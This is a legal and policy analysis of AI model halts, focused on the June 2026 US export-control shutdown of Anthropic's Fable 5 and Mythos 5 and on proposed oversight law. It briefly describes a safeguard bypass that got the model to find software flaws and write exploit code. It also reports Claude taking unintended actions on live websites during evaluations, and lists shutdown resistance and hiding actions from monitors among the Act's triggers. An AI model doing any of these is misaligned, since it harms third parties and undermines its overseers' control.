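American export-control law gives a developer far less procedural protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in August 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China.

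Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts almost everything the department does under that law from the main provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. The department generally does not have to take public comment on new rules, hold formal hearings, or give brief grounds for a refusal as section 555 would otherwise require, and its actions are generally not subject to ordinary court review. The main exception is for civil penalties, which require a hearing.

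Under the department's regulations, a company has 45 days to appeal an individual decision to the Under Secretary who runs export controls. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal. Because the Secretary signed the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, an appeal by this route would have gone to the decision-maker's subordinate.

Courts provide little further protection. When the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel challenged its place on an export blacklist, the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption ruled out ordinary review. The company could argue only that the department had clearly exceeded its powers, and in 2022 it failed to get an injunction. Constitutional claims are probably still available, because the Supreme Court treats them as barred only if Congress has said so very clearly. A developer could therefore still rely on *Barchi* and *Mallen*.

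There are good reasons for some of this. A company that knew a restriction was coming could ship its products first, much as the Chicago warehouse might have moved its poultry. The evidence may also come from spies. But these reasons mostly support skipping the hearing before a halt, and are weaker grounds for denying one afterward. Once a model is offline, the developer can't rush it out of the country, and federal judges already read classified evidence in private.

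The department also has a procedure of its own that shows a quick later review is possible. When it believes that a company is about to break the export rules, it can issue a temporary denial order, which stops the company from exporting without any advance notice. The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU Article 18 | US licence requirement by letter | US temporary denial order |
|---|---|---|---|
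| Chance to respond first | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | None required | None required |
| Grounds | Exact grounds | No general duty to give them | Must describe the imminent violation |
| Expiry | None set | None set | Usually after 180 days, but renewable |
| Review afterwards | By the same authority, promptly | By the Under Secretary, within a reasonable time | A judge's recommendation within 10 working days of an appeal, and a final decision within 5 more |

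A developer whose model went offline because of a letter would do much better under the temporary denial procedure, because it would get a decision about three weeks after appealing. The department would still make the final decision, but an administrative law judge would have examined the evidence first.

### Halts by developers

Developers also halt their own work, and most of these halts need far less procedure. OpenAI, for example, paused training in September 2026. A training pause leaves existing models in service, so customers lose nothing that a hearing would protect. The company bears most of the burden, through idle computers and time lost to rivals.

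*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The restriction was partial, since staff could still test models offline. It protected the owners of those websites, who had never agreed to take part in a test. But it may also make the tests less realistic, and if it lasts too long, a fault that appears only on the live internet could go unnoticed until after release.

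A developer that switches off a product affects many more people. When xAI turned off Grok's replies on X in July 2025, its users had no say. A developer's contract with a hospital or a bank could at least promise immediate notice, a reason and access to an older model during the halt.

The greater danger is that a developer will halt too late, because it doesn't bear all the harm. Suppose lawsuits and a damaged reputation would cost the developer a tenth of the $20 million in daily harm, and a halt would cost it $3 million a day in revenue. Its own threshold for halting is then 3 / (2 + 3), or 60%. If the probability of danger is between 20% and 60%, a halt would benefit the public, but the developer has no financial reason to order one. A government therefore needs its own power to halt a model, even if every developer has a good internal policy.

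Some halts that look voluntary will follow an informal request from the government, as GPT-5.6's limited launch did. Officials should have to put such requests in writing, with the grounds and expiry date that an order would need.

### Who should start and end a halt

The person who first sees the danger should be able to start a short halt. On the figures above, a four-hour halt costs about $0.8 million if the alarm is false and prevents about $3.3 million of harm if it is real. An engineer on night duty at a developer should be able to order one without waking an executive. But if twenty engineers have this power and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any month, there will be at least one false alarm in about 18% of months. A halt longer than a few hours should need approval from a senior person outside the team that runs the product.

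A government halt should require more procedure from the start, because it affects a company's competitors and can serve political ends. A named senior official should sign it, state the grounds and attach the second evaluator's result.

The person who ordered a halt will tend to defend it, and the developer's product team will be eager to end it, so someone else should decide when it ends. In American aviation law, when the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate citing an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there really is one. The Board must answer within five days and decide the whole case within 60. A reviewer of AI halts could likewise check quickly whether the evidence meets the threshold for a halt, then hold a full hearing.

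An expiry date does little good if the official can keep renewing the halt. The Securities and Exchange Commission could suspend trading in a company's shares for ten days without a hearing, and it stopped trading in one company's shares for more than a year by issuing one suspension after another. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the Commission could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. An official who wants to renew an AI halt a second time should likewise have to produce new evidence or win at a hearing.

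The rules must also assign the burden of proof. In Chicago the inspectors had to prove that the poultry was bad, whereas Mallen had to show that he was not a threat to his bank. The government should carry the burden for an AI halt, since it acted before hearing the developer. But the developer holds the logs and the model, so the halt should continue for as long as it refuses to let the reviewer examine them.

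## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, which The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes as a first. There was no hearing before or after the order.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against attack. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

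On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details.

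Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

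Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and public access resumed on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

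### What process Anthropic received

| Element | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Notice | Talks on the Friday, a 90-minute deadline, then an order that took effect at once |
| Evidence | A spoken description from the government |
| Reasons | The legal provisions, with no facts |
| Appeal | To an Under Secretary, with the order still in force |

The evidence was a little better than the table suggests. Anthropic soon obtained a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it could at least guess what it had to respond to.

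Officials were worried about hacking, but Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. He cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models. This was worse than giving no reason, because a developer that responded to the letter as written would have addressed the wrong concern.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who would have heard an appeal, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed the order because the rules did not require them to. The government has not published its risk evaluation.

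### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side the next day. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable. He also said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that, on this account, the order was a reluctant last resort.

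Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the results were ordinary. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

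The two sides agree that a bypass existed and that Anthropic did not withdraw Fable when officials first asked. They disagree about what an attacker could have done with the bypass. Anthropic's tests are strong evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but they do not show how far the same technique could go. To find that out, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only a model of Mythos's ability can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but its published account does not describe a test of that kind.

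An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. This is a reasonable argument for treating Fable differently from GPT-5.5, because a small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous.

The outside evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said that the researchers had asked questions "normal defenders would ask AI". According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security teams often use demonstrations like the one in the report to understand and repair flaws. Anthropic also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's summary of their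 view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but the government has published nothing to contradict that summary.

Sacks may still have been right about how the company behaved. Anthropic produced a fix in under three weeks, so it could presumably have promised one on the Friday. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that an offer to fix the fault or pause access would have prevented the order.

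### Legal authority and the Legion suit

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department had previously used to restrict Nvidia's chip sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited covers users from specific countries, including Russia and China, yet he applied it to nearly everyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident. It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. The rules treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable never sees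 its weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Rozenshtein points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not already do so.

Commerce could reply that access to a model leaks its technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the rules already let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could instead count as controlled technology if they would help someone build hacking tools. That might have supported restricting those answers, but Lutnick's letter covered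 the models as a whole.

The government has a stronger case for controlling the weights, which are clearly technology. Such a control would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to repair the fault.

No court has ruled on these questions. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and that the executive could not regulate AI in this way without clear authorisation from Congress. It asked the judge to set the order aside.

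Legion dropped the suit once the models were available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it, and officials can then use the same power again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for new models.

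### The balancing test

The private interest was substantial, but probably smaller than the number of users suggests. Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so most customers lost only Fable's advantage over the next best model. Fable had also been available to them for only three days. Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", but it had operated without Fable until June 9, and any competitor that relied on Fable lost it the same evening.

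Other people had more to lose, though they had no part in the decision. Mythos's users were trying to find flaws before attackers did, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while evaluating the models.

On the second factor, the risk of error was high. Lutnick acted within about a day of receiving a private company's report, and nobody has published an independent test, done before he signed the letter, that reproduced a serious danger. Kessler's evaluation would reduce this risk if officials completed it before acting. An extra safeguard would have been unusually valuable because a competent evaluator could test the main point in dispute.

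The government's interest was very strong. If a foreign intelligence service really could have used Fable to break into power stations, a two-week hearing beforehand would have been absurd. That justified acting quickly, but telling Anthropic what the danger was would not have slowed anything down and might have sped up the repair. Better procedure would perhaps have required a weekend of work from a few evaluators and a page of reasons.

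The earlier example of halts assumed that a dangerous model does $20 million of harm a day and that halting a safe one costs $5 million a day. These figures give a rough idea of what a one-day test is worth. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and they use the stronger of the two tests in that example, which correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones.

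| What officials do | Expected loss over 18 days |
|---|---|
| Leave the model on | $108 million |
| Halt it for all 18 days | $63 million |
| Leave it on for a day of testing, then halt it only if the test is positive | $22 million |
| Halt it for a day of testing, then continue only if the test is positive | $20 million |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the test, and it makes little difference whether officials halt the model first or leave it on during the day of testing. The test loses its value only if officials are already more than about 69% sure of the danger, because then even a clean result should not persuade them to lift the halt.

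### What better procedure would have changed

If Anthropic was right, a one-day technical check would have shown that older models could do the same things, and the halt would have ended by Saturday night or never begun. If Sacks was right, the check would have confirmed that the bypass allowed something older models could not do. The halt would have continued, but officials would have had a result to show Anthropic, its customers and a judge. The evaluators would have needed to try harder tasks than the ones in Amazon's report, since repeating those could not have settled the question.

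Written reasons would have helped whether Sacks's or Anthropic's account is correct. If Sacks is right, Anthropic would have had a specific fault to repair and less excuse for describing the order as a misunderstanding. If Anthropic is right, Lutnick would have had to explain why a few ordinary software flaws called for a worldwide order under a rule about military intelligence. Officials often have good grounds for keeping evidence from a company, but here Anthropic already had what it believed was the report.

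A narrower order could have prevented much of the disruption. The nationality rule did not fit either account of the danger. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, and as the R Street Institute points out, nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers on to a foreigner. The order also covered Mythos, although a flaw in Fable's safeguards is little evidence about a model that has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted organisations. If officials objected to foreigners having such a capable model at all, that objection was separate from the bypass and would have applied before Amazon called.

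They could instead have told Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to an older model for a few days. Fable's filters already pass blocked requests to an older model, so this would have meant widening them temporarily. Lawyers, teachers and most programmers could have kept using Fable. On Sacks's account, this would have been enough only if the bypass could not also defeat the wider filters, so the evaluators would have had to test that too. If the wider filters failed, a full halt would have been the right choice.

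A ten-day expiry would have ended the order on June 22 unless Lutnick renewed it. The shutdown would have been eight days shorter if Anthropic's account is right, but if Sacks's is right, Lutnick could have renewed the order by showing that the fault was still there. An expiry date would also have weakened Lutnick's bargaining position in the talks. He wrote in the June 26 letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which goes well beyond repairing one fault. Anthropic may have agreed to this gladly, but it was not in a good position to refuse while its best products were offline indefinitely.

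The procedure was faulty whichever account is true, but the halt itself may still have been right. A 30% chance of serious danger on Friday evening exceeded the 20% threshold worked out earlier, so it was enough to justify switching the model off. On Anthropic's account, the mistake was keeping the model off for another 17 days when a weekend's work could have shown whether it was seriously dangerous.

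The outcome does not settle the dispute either, since Sacks can say the order produced a repair that Anthropic had refused to make, while Anthropic can say it spent 18 days fixing something trivial. Based on the published evidence, most of the halt was probably unnecessary. The government may have better evidence that it has not released, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does without a written finding.

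### Rasser's emergency review

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes a new agency, built on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with its own legal power to act in emergencies. It would check a credible report of an acute threat within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. An independent evaluator would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or deliver a written determination within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadline.

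He would also match the remedy to the danger:

- a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass
- limited access and better logging for moderate help to criminals
- temporary restrictions when a dangerous ability sits behind safeguards that people can bypass
- an emergency order for an acute threat to national security

This would have been much better than what happened in June. Rasser argues convincingly that three days would be enough to test a frontier model, because the agency would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already examined before release. The center has experience with such work from more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Rasser supports funding of $100 million a year.

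The deadlines need some adjustment. If the danger is real, leaving the model on for 72 hours would do $60 million of harm by the figures above, so the agency should be able to order a short halt while it checks. Thirty days is also too long to wait for reasons. In the June case, the written determination would have been due around July 12, eleven days after Fable returned. It would be more useful for the agency to give a page of grounds on the first day and a fuller finding at the end of the 72 hours. The 30 days could then be the limit for a complete decision.

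The graded remedies would not have ended the dispute by themselves, because someone still has to decide how serious a bypass is. Anthropic would have called this one narrow and in need of a patch, and Sacks would have called it an acute threat.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic is drafting a scale for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions about a bypass:

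1. How much more can a user do with it than with existing tools?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first question and fairly low on the second. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic itself described the technique as relatively simple. The fourth is harder to judge, because the researchers reported the technique privately but other people might also have found it.

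The four scores should not be added together, because how easy or well known a bypass is hardly matters if it gives an attacker nothing that a free model does not already provide. The question of what the attacker gains should come first, and a very low score on it should normally rule out a halt. The other three scores then help decide how fast to act.

Under the first question, the same bypass will score lower as rivals release more capable models, even if it does just as much damage. Each developer could then point to the others as a reason to do nothing. An evaluator should therefore also record how much harm the ability could do in absolute terms.

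Anthropic promises to start work on the most severe bypasses immediately, but its example is one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. A halt would be more useful before such attacks begin. The scale is unfinished, and Anthropic says it expects changes. A developer could reasonably use the scale to sort incoming reports, but officials should not let a developer score a bypass of its own model.

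### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow down, restrict or shut off their models. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take proportionate action. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or escaping its developer's control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.

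| | June order | Rasser's proposal | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials may act | Risk of military-intelligence use | Credible report of an acute threat | After an incident has occurred |
| Reasons | Legal provisions only | Written determination within 30 days | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
| First review | By the Secretary's subordinate | By an independent evaluator | By the same Secretary, within five days of a petition |
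| Review by a court | Very limited | Yes | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit |
| If officials miss the deadline | No fixed deadline | The order lapses | The developer loses its petition |

The Act would not have covered the June case, because researchers found the bypass and the bill excludes structured testing. It also would not have prevented the order, since it does not change the export-control power. Its triggers mostly concern a model's own behavior, while the worry about Fable was that people would misuse it.

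The bill's best features are the duty to act proportionately and the clear right to go to court. It would also have regulators consider whether developers should be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of a model, which would make a halt much less disruptive. A fine of up to $20 million a day gives developers good reason to obey.

The bill's appeal process is weak. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the bill does not entitle it to learn the grounds for the order first. The order stays in force during the appeal. If the Secretary does nothing for five days, the developer loses, so an official can reject a petition without reading it. The order should instead lapse unless the Secretary answers with reasons, which would be a simple change. The bill also sets no expiry date, so an order could outlast the incident that led to it.

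Requiring an incident first goes too far, although it protects developers from speculative orders. If an evaluator confirms that a model will help anyone attack a hospital, officials should not have to wait for an attack. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to an article on his office's website. That is sensible for a shutdown power, since nobody can recall published weights.

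### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The June order was the administration's second major action against Anthropic in four months. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company let the military use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products.

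The procedure depended on which law Hegseth used. According to Lawfare, one statute gives a company 30 days' notice, a chance to respond, and review in the D.C. Circuit. The other lets the Pentagon act entirely internally, without notifying the company or hearing its response. Hegseth used both. He made his formal determination under the first on March 3. Anthropic received a notice on March 4 but did not get the determination until March 19, according to the company's brief, Anthropic (2026). By then the Pentagon had ordered its offices to remove Claude.

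The first statute lets an agency act before giving notice if national security urgently requires it. The removal order makes such urgency hard to believe, because it gave offices up to 180 days to comply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Removing software from military systems takes time, but the Pentagon could have heard Anthropic's objections during the first 30 of those days without delaying the removal.

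The courts have disagreed. In March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the government's actions and found that it had probably violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice or chance to respond. In August she set aside the designation under the second statute. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes as "slim" the record that the government produced to justify its actions. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), she also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

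On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the first statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military work. He held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The two rulings concern different statutes, so both could stand.

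Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice and response that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

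The government has a better case for a light procedure here than it had in June. It was acting as a customer, and an army should be able to stop buying software whose maker reserves a say in how the army fights. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this argument against Lin's decision. Anthropic also knew what the dispute was about, because it had been negotiating the contract terms for weeks. But Hegseth's announcement went beyond ending a contract by barring defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

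Each case would have benefited from a different safeguard. A one-day check would have been useless to Hegseth, because no laboratory can test in a day whether Anthropic would someday sabotage its own product. Giving Anthropic a chance to respond would have helped more, because it could have offered technical guarantees or a narrower exclusion.

The case also shows that courts can do little about a short halt. The D.C. Circuit agreed in April that the dispute needed a speedy decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), but it did not decide until late September, almost seven months after Hegseth's announcement. At the same pace, a challenge to the June order would have ended in January 2027.
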